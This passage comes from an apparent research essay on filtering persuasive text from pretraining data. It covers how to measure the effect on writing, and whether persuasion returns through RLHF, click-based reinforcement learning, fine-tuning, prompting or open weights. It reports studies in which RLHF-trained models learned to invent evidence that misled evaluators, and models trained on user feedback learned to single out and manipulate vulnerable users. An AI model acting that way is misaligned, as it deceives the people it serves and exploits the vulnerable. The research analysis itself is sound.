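All these ablations measure whether a model picks the right answer. A model could do this well and still write bad letters. The mixture that Wettig and colleagues calculated shows how much this can matter. It cuts creative writing by more than four-fifths and product pages by only about half, so a developer guided by those two benchmarks would treat creative writing as more expendable than product pages.

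Developers have probably already changed models' writing in this way without noticing. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) describes how cleaning rules altered the form of web text. One rule discarded every heading because headings don't end in full stops. Each rule improved the score developers were watching but left no record of its effect on the text's structure.

Perplexity is an unreliable substitute for a writing test because it can move in the opposite direction to ability. It equals $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average loss on text the model has not seen, so a lower value means better prediction. In experiments by Wettig and colleagues, the FineWeb-Edu filter raised the benchmark average from 51.6 to 54.2 per cent, while perplexity on ordinary web text worsened from 12.1 to 14.7. When Khan and colleagues removed literary text, perplexity on Québec French improved from 15.9 to 10.5,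 but the model lost its regional expressions.

Filtering out persuasive text would almost certainly worsen a model's perplexity on the whole web, simply because the web contains advertisements. A developer would learn more by measuring perplexity separately on novels, reports and instructions, though even this measures how well the model predicts other people's sentences, not how well it writes its own.

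A few studies score writing, but they vary the fine-tuning examples, not the pretraining corpus. In *Scaling Creative Writing Beyond Story-Centric Data with Attribute-Guided Genre Expansion* (2026), human raters scored models' writing on 50 prompts. The model fine-tuned on examples from many genres scored 59.3, while models fine-tuned on two existing sets of writing examples scored 57.7 and 56.9. The gap is small, and the sets also differed in how they were made, so genre variety may not be the cause.

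*COIG-Writer* (2025) reports that specialised Chinese creative-writing examples reliably improved the model's stories only when each was accompanied by about 12 general examples. Both results fit the idea that good prose draws on many kinds of text. They can't show what happens when a model has never read one of those kinds, because all the models had already had ordinary pretraining.

### A test of general writing

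Researchers could test the full, filtered and random-cut models already proposed for finding the source of persuasive skill, again comparing the filtered model with the random-cut one.

Existing writing benchmarks can supply some of the tasks. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,239 requests in Chinese and English, covering 100 kinds of writing from patents to podcast scripts. A language model writes five criteria for each request, and a smaller model trained as a critic scores the answer on each criterion from 1 to 10. The critic agreed with human judges 83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 and 59 per cent for methods that used the same criteria for every request.

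The average score from such a benchmark would be misleading here, because 195 of the requests, or 16 per cent, are for advertising and marketing. If a filter lowered only those scores by 2 points, the average would fall by about 0.3, and a critic could present this as damage to general writing. The other categories also include persuasion, such as investor pitches, government speeches, defence pleas and policy advocacy.

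The scoring criteria can have the same problem. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026), another benchmark, lists rhetorical questions and appeals to urgency among the features a request may ask for. A model that had lost these copywriting habits would score lower on style.

It would be better to ask for pairs of texts, one meant to persuade and one that uses the same material without persuading.

| Kind of writing | Version meant to persuade | Plain version |
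|---|---|---|
| Essay | Argue that the town should build the bypass | Explain how the bypass would change traffic |
| Job application | Write a cover letter from a CV | Turn the CV into a short career history |
| Grant proposal | Make the case for funding a study | Describe the study's methods |
| Health message | Urge parents to have a child vaccinated against measles | State who needs the vaccine, when and where |
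| Opinion column | Write a reply that attacks the column | Summarise the column so that its author would accept the summary |
| Fiction | A swindler talks a widow out of her savings | The widow shows the swindler round her house |

Raters who don't know which model wrote a text then score how well it does its job, from 1 to 10. Let $p$ be a model's average score on the persuasive versions and $q$ its average on the plain ones, with $r$ for the random-cut model and $f$ for the filtered one. The general damage $D$ and the loss specific to persuasive tasks $S$ are

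$$D=q_r-q_f,\qquad S=(p_r-p_f)-(q_r-q_f)$$

Suppose the random-cut model scores 7.4 on the persuasive versions and 7.6 on the plain ones, and the filtered model scores 6.5 and 7.4. The score on the persuasive versions is 0.9 points lower, but 0.2 of that is general damage that also appears in the plain versions. The remaining 0.7 is specific to the tasks the filter was meant to affect. If both scores had fallen by 0.9 points, the filter would simply have made the model worse at writing in general.

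The pairs are not perfectly matched, since a cover letter is harder to write than a career history, but this matters less because both models face the same difficulty. An average over the six pairs could still hide a serious loss in one of them, so a developer should report each pair separately. In the fiction row, both versions belong to general writing, for reasons given below, so a developer should count both towards $D$.

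Raters also need specific things to check. For the essay, they might check whether each paragraph follows from the one before and whether the facts match a sheet given to every model. For the summary, they can mark which of the column's claims appear, which are missing, and whether the model added its own objections. They should check the cover letter against the CV, because a model can make a letter more impressive by inventing a qualification.

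Detecting a small loss requires many texts. If scores vary between texts with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 0.2 points takes roughly 880 texts from each model, by the formula used earlier for readers. Giving both models the same prompts would reduce that number. *Scaling Creative Writing Beyond Story-Centric Data with Attribute-Guided Genre Expansion* used 50 prompts in its comparison by human raters, far too few to rule out a loss of this size.

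Wu and colleagues' critic could reduce the work, but a developer should not rely on it alone. A model with 7 billion parameters rose from 7.4 to 8.5 on the benchmark after fine-tuning on 12,000 examples that the critic had helped select, passing the 7.9 scored by a model ten times its size. The small model's writing may have improved, or the model may have learned to produce text that the critic rates highly.

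Researchers should run the tests before any extensive post-training, which can make different models sound alike. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) finds that post-training narrows the themes, emotions and styles in models' fiction. It has base models continue the opening of a human story. The same method would suit the fiction and essay tasks, but cover letters and summaries would again require light instruction tuning.

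### When the loss is the intended effect

Argumentative essays, cover letters, grant proposals and health messages all count as persuasion under the definition used here. If a model trained on filtered data writes them less convincingly but just as clearly and accurately, the filter has worked. A developer therefore cannot consistently promise both less persuasive skill and cover letters that are as convincing as before.

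Reducing a model's persuasive skill can do harm even when that is the filter's intended effect. Parents who ignore a dull message about measles are not helped by the fact that the same filter weakened propaganda. An applicant who writes poorly in English may depend on a model for a letter that a confident native speaker could write unaided. These harms should be considered when deciding whether to filter at all, but they are not evidence that a filter was badly targeted.

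A grant proposal can contain both persuasive writing and plain explanation. Reviewers need to follow the methods, budget and timetable, and a model that muddled these would be a worse writer by any standard. The opening, which explains why the work deserves money, is closer to a sales pitch. Raters can score the two parts separately to check whether filtering has weakened only the opening, as intended.

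A fair summary of an opinion column is meant to inform, even though its subject is persuasion, so any loss of skill at writing one counts as damage. This is also one of the tasks most at risk, given that models trained on less toxic text became worse at recognising toxicity. A model trained on almost no opinion columns might report a joke as a claim, or miss that the writer concedes a point in order to dismiss it in the next paragraph. Newspaper readers, students and content moderators all need summaries without such mistakes.

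Fiction is the hardest case. When a swindler in a novel persuades a widow to hand over her money, the author isn't trying to get money from the reader. Losing the skill to write such scenes would therefore harm the model's writing, and the harm could be considerable. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) argues that fiction often depends on deception, moral ambiguity and unreliable narrators, which developers train assistants to avoid. The model could still learn such scenes from novels if a filter removed only advertisements and opinion columns, but a filter that looked for manipulative passages would be more likely to remove the scenes themselves.

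But anyone can copy the swindler's speech out of the story and send it to a real widow. A model that writes the scene convincingly has kept much of the skill the filter was supposed to remove, and a user could use that skill by asking for a story. A developer therefore can't fully protect this kind of writing and also fully remove the skill. The fiction scores should appear beside the results of the persuasion test, so readers can compare the loss in fiction quality with the reduction in persuasive skill.

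## Whether the skill returns after filtering

A model whose pretraining data was filtered to keep out persuasive skill could still gain that skill from developers' further training or from text that users put in its prompt. Several experiments have made small models more persuasive through further training, but all of those models had apparently been pretrained on a great deal of persuasive text. The experiments therefore don't show that further training can build the skill in a model that never had it.

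### Training on human approval

Even ordinary post-training could restore some of the persuasive skill that filtering removed. Light instruction tuning seems mostly to draw out what a base model can already do, as the pilot with 10,000 examples suggested, so a filtered model should gain little from it unless the examples include persuasive answers. Reinforcement learning on human approval is riskier because it can reward persuasion that nobody asked for. The reward model learns which answers people prefer, and if people can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, the assistant earns as much reward for being convincing as for being correct.

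Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model received a long passage, a question and two possible answers, and had to choose an answer and argue for it. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots. They then gave 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, three minutes to decide which answer was right.

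| | Trained on judgements of arguments | Trained on Chatbot Arena preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in evaluators' approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Evaluators' overall error rate | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |

The model's answers hardly became more accurate. With the first reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make false arguments consistent.

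The Chatbot Arena result is more relevant to filtering because those preferences cover general chat and nobody collected them to teach persuasion. Still, the evaluators had limited time, and they were judging what a passage said rather than forming an opinion on a policy. The model had also trained on answers and arguments before reinforcement learning, so it had already learned the form of an argument.

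Training on user approval can also teach a model whom to manipulate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned manipulation and deception. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Real users may react differently, and the experiment measured the models' tendencies more than their skill at arguing on request. But an average over all users could easily miss behaviour aimed at one in fifty. A developer who tests a filter only on the base model would also miss any persuasion that later training on user feedback brings back.

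### Training on clicks

The pretraining loss does not measure whether an advertisement sold anything, but advertising companies have click records that come close to measuring this. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used Meta's records to compare past advertisements that differed only in their text. They trained a reward model to predict which version people had clicked more often, then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write text that the reward model scored highly.

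For ten weeks in 2024, Meta offered 34,849 American advertisers rewrites of their text from either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate selected advertisements. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7 per cent higher click-through rate, which would be, for example, 32 clicks per 1,000 views instead of 30. The result is only moderately certain (p = 0.03), and the experiment didn't measure purchases, but it did measure what people did outside a survey.

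The model's writing may not explain the whole gain. Advertisers chose which suggestions to use and could edit them. Those with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more versions of their text, which gave Meta's delivery system more options for selecting the most effective one.

A model learns from click data which wording works. Pretraining never supplied that information, so filtering the pretraining data can't remove this source of skill. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a 2024 review, suggests that models rewarded directly for persuading people might discover methods that their operators don't understand. That is speculation, and AdLlama's modest gain gives it little support.

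### Training on persuasive examples

The most direct way to restore the skill would be to train a filtered model on the kind of text it had missed. The closest recent experiment is *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, an October 2026 preprint by Dalmiere and colleagues. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant already altered to refuse fewer requests and trained it first on web pages promoting conspiracy theories, then on claims paired with arguments, and finally, using preference optimisation, on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments.

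The team assigned each of 835 American adults to one of five groups. Participants read short texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny, and rated their agreement before and after each text. The models tailored their texts to each participant's background and values, but the neutral texts were the same for everyone.

| Text from | Participants | Average attitude change |
|---|---|---|
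| Nobody (neutral text) | 156 | 0.056 |
| Model after conspiracy pages | 164 | 0.103 |
| The same model after arguments | 175 | 0.178 |
| The same model after preference optimisation | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

The effect size $d$ expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations:

$$d=\frac{M_2-M_1}{s}$$

After training on arguments, the model's effect relative to the neutral text more than doubled, from 0.046 to 0.122. This difference in means is 0.076 and the standard deviation $s$ is about 0.25, so $d$ is 0.30.

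Preference optimisation added almost nothing ($d$ = 0.03). But with about 175 people in each group, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so a useful gain remains possible. The preference pairs also came from the same collection as the arguments, so the model may have had little left to learn from them.

It is unclear whether the arguments made the model more persuasive than it was at the start, because no group in the experiment read texts it produced before it was trained on conspiracy pages. That training may have made the model less persuasive, and the arguments might only have repaired the damage. Repair could also explain why Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant gain when they fine-tuned ordinary chat models on successful conversations. It is the more worrying explanation for someone assessing a filter, since it would mean that a limited set of arguments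 can restore a weakened skill. But conspiracy pages are themselves persuasive text, so a model trained on them is a poor substitute for one trained on none.

### Why GPT-4 did no better than neutral text

GPT-4's texts were no more persuasive than the neutral ones ($d$ = −0.01), although many larger studies have found that language models persuade people. The preprint suggests that a general model needs tailoring or a special prompt to be persuasive, but GPT-4 had both in this experiment.

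The comparison may be part of the explanation. Each neutral text was a single sentence asserting the position, such as "The penny should stay in circulation", whereas the control group in the 2024 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues read nothing. People who read the single sentence moved towards its position by clearly more than zero, perhaps because of the assertion or because they answered the same question twice. Some of the effect that other studies attribute to a model's arguments may come from simply stating the claim.

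The format can't explain the result, because Hackenburg and colleagues also tested fixed messages of about 200 words and found effects of 6 or 7 points. Sample size may matter more, since the 95 per cent interval for GPT-4 against the neutral text runs from about −0.23 to 0.21, and the study could therefore have missed a small effect.

The statistics are also inconsistent. In a supplementary analysis, Dalmiere and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 beat the neutral text by 0.096, 0.127 and 0.151 among people with low, medium and high initial agreement. If so, GPT-4 should also have beaten the neutral text on average, by about as much as the model trained on arguments did. But the averages for the GPT-4 and neutral-text groups differ by only 0.002. Until the researchers explain this discrepancy, the result is weak evidence against the larger studies.

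The neutral sentences are still worth copying in a test of a filter, as a control group that reads only the bare claim. If a filtered model moves readers by 4 points and the bare claim moves them by 3, the model's arguments have added only 1 point. Without the control group, all 4 points could be mistaken for skill that remained after filtering.

### Experiments in which models were the judges

Two other studies report that small models learned to persuade, but neither measured whether the trained model changed anyone's mind. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, collected 180 million posts from companies' Twitter accounts. They extracted about 1.6 million pairs of posts in which the same account said much the same thing within 45 days but one version drew far more likes. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on these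 data, partly to turn the less popular version into the more popular one.

Another model, which the team called the Oracle, judged the results. It compared posts from different models, and the team turned its verdicts into Elo ratings, as in chess. The chance that one competitor beats another depends on the difference $\Delta$ between their ratings:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

The best version of the small model scored 1,299, compared with 1,251 for GPT-4o and 1,213 for GPT-4, so it should beat GPT-4o 57 per cent of the time and GPT-4 62 per cent of the time.

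The Oracle was trained on the same collection of posts as the small model, so it may have favoured writing that resembled its training data. Even on pairs it had already seen, it picked the more popular post only about 81 per cent of the time. A like is also weak evidence of persuasion, since many people who like a company's post already follow the company. Singh and colleagues did collect reactions from people, but used them to test whether models could predict how people would react.

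Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used a model as the audience during training as well as testing. They drew on Bayesian persuasion, a theory in which a sender chooses what information to reveal to a receiver who updates beliefs rationally. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote the messages, and a larger Llama model stated its position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The reward was

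$$r=v(a)-\hat v(\mu_0)$$

where $v(a)$ is the score of the receiver's final position and $\hat v(\mu_0)$ is the score expected from its initial belief. If the receiver moved from 3 to 5, the sender earned 2. The table shows the average gain over three rounds of messages, using the first of two training methods. The other gave similar results.

| Model acting as audience | Gain before training | Gain after training |
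|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, also used in training | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |

The trained model improved with all three audiences, so it hadn't merely learned the weaknesses of one. But the audience mattered more than the training. The untrained small model moved Mistral more than three times as far as the trained one moved Llama. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, moved Llama by 1.27.

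Cheng and You used human participants only as a check, asking 45 people to read transcripts and say whether the Llama model's changes of position were reasonable. The participants didn't give their own opinions on the issues, so the experiment can't show that training made the model better at persuading people.

### What the starting models had already read

All the models in the table are Meta's Llama models or derived from them, and as far as anyone knows, none was pretrained on data with the persuasive text filtered out.

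| Study | Starting model | What changed | Whose response counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Training on approval | People's |
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat 7B | Training on click data | People's |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, altered | Training on arguments | People's |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | Replies picked by a reward model | People's |
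| Singh and colleagues | Vicuna 1.5 13B | Training on popular posts | A model's |
| Cheng and You | Llama 3.2 3B | Training against a model | A model's |

Further training may have worked because the models' pretraining data included persuasive text. Reinforcement learning, like picking the best of several replies, works only if the model already gives persuasive answers some of the time. A model pretrained without persuasive text might produce nothing worth rewarding at first, and so improve slowly. Or it might combine facts and clear prose into a decent argument within a few attempts. We can't tell from these studies which would happen.

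One result suggests that what a model learns in pretraining persists through later training. Singh and colleagues trained a model to say which of two posts had received more likes, and its accuracy rose from 50 per cent, the level of guessing, to 80 per cent. They then repeated the training with every label reversed. A model with no prior leaning should have learned the reversed labels equally well and scored 20 per cent on the true ones. After 4 million reversed examples, the model still scored 38 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to what it had learned in pretraining.

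The same test could serve as an inexpensive early check on a filter, since it needs no human readers. If a filtered model fell to 20 per cent while a model trained on randomly cut data stayed near 38 per cent, the filter would have removed some of the model's sense of what appeals to people. But the test measures whether a model recognises popular posts, and a model could fail it and still write a persuasive letter.

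To measure recovery itself, researchers could give the filtered and random-cut models the same persuasive examples in stages, and test both on readers each time. If $C_0$ is the gap between the two models' persuasive effects after light tuning and $C_k$ is the gap after $k$ persuasive examples, the share of the filter's effect that survives is

$$\rho_k=\frac{C_k}{C_0}$$

If the gap is 1.2 points at first and 0.3 after 10,000 examples, a quarter of the effect has survived. Confirming a 0.3-point gap would take about 109,000 readers for each model, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points. In practice, researchers could show that most of the effect had disappeared, but rarely that all of it had.

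### Examples and facts in the prompt

A user may be able to restore some of the skill without training by putting persuasive examples in the prompt, as Goldstein and colleagues did with GPT-3. In the Twitter experiment, GPT-4 improved a net 13 per cent of posts without examples and 18 per cent with five popular posts in the prompt, as measured by the Oracle. The specially trained model reached 60 per cent. Examples helped much less than training, but GPT-4 had probably been trained on many popular posts already. A model trained on none might gain more from five examples, or it might fail to copy the features that made them popular.

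Web search could give a filtered model examples of persuasive text as well as facts, and the facts may matter more. In the 2025 experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. A filtered model could look up a road's accident figures and copy the strongest points from a campaign's website. It would still have to fit them to the reader's objections, but the website may answer those too. A developer who plans to release a filtered model with search should therefore test it with search on.

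### Public weights and company interfaces

How long a filter's effect lasts also depends on who can train the model. If a developer publishes the weights (the model's parameters), anyone can download and retrain the model, and the developer can no longer monitor its use or suspend accounts. Filtering is attractive in this case because its effect is built into the weights.

That effect may be easy to reverse, however, because the advertisements and speeches that a filter removes are still on the web. Training on 1 per cent of the 54 billion persuasive tokens removed in the experiment proposed earlier would take about 0.4 per cent of the computing power used to pretrain the filtered model. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to restore the skill, but document-filtered models relearned medicine relatively easily, which suggests that it might be.

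A company that serves a model only through its own interface can refuse to let customers retrain it or can inspect their training data. It can't fully prevent customers from using a reward model to choose among the model's replies. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that this method increased persuasiveness much less on commercial models than on open ones. They suspect that the commercial models' replies were too similar to offer much choice. A customer would also need a large set of conversations to train the reward model, but a well-funded campaign could collect them.

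For such a company, a filter adds to existing safeguards. Its main benefit would be that anyone who got past the model's rules would be using a less persuasive model. The company's own post-training could easily undo that benefit. In one part of the 2025 study, post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent. To prevent this, the company would have to exclude persuasive answers from its instruction examples and check whether its raters reward answers for being convincing.
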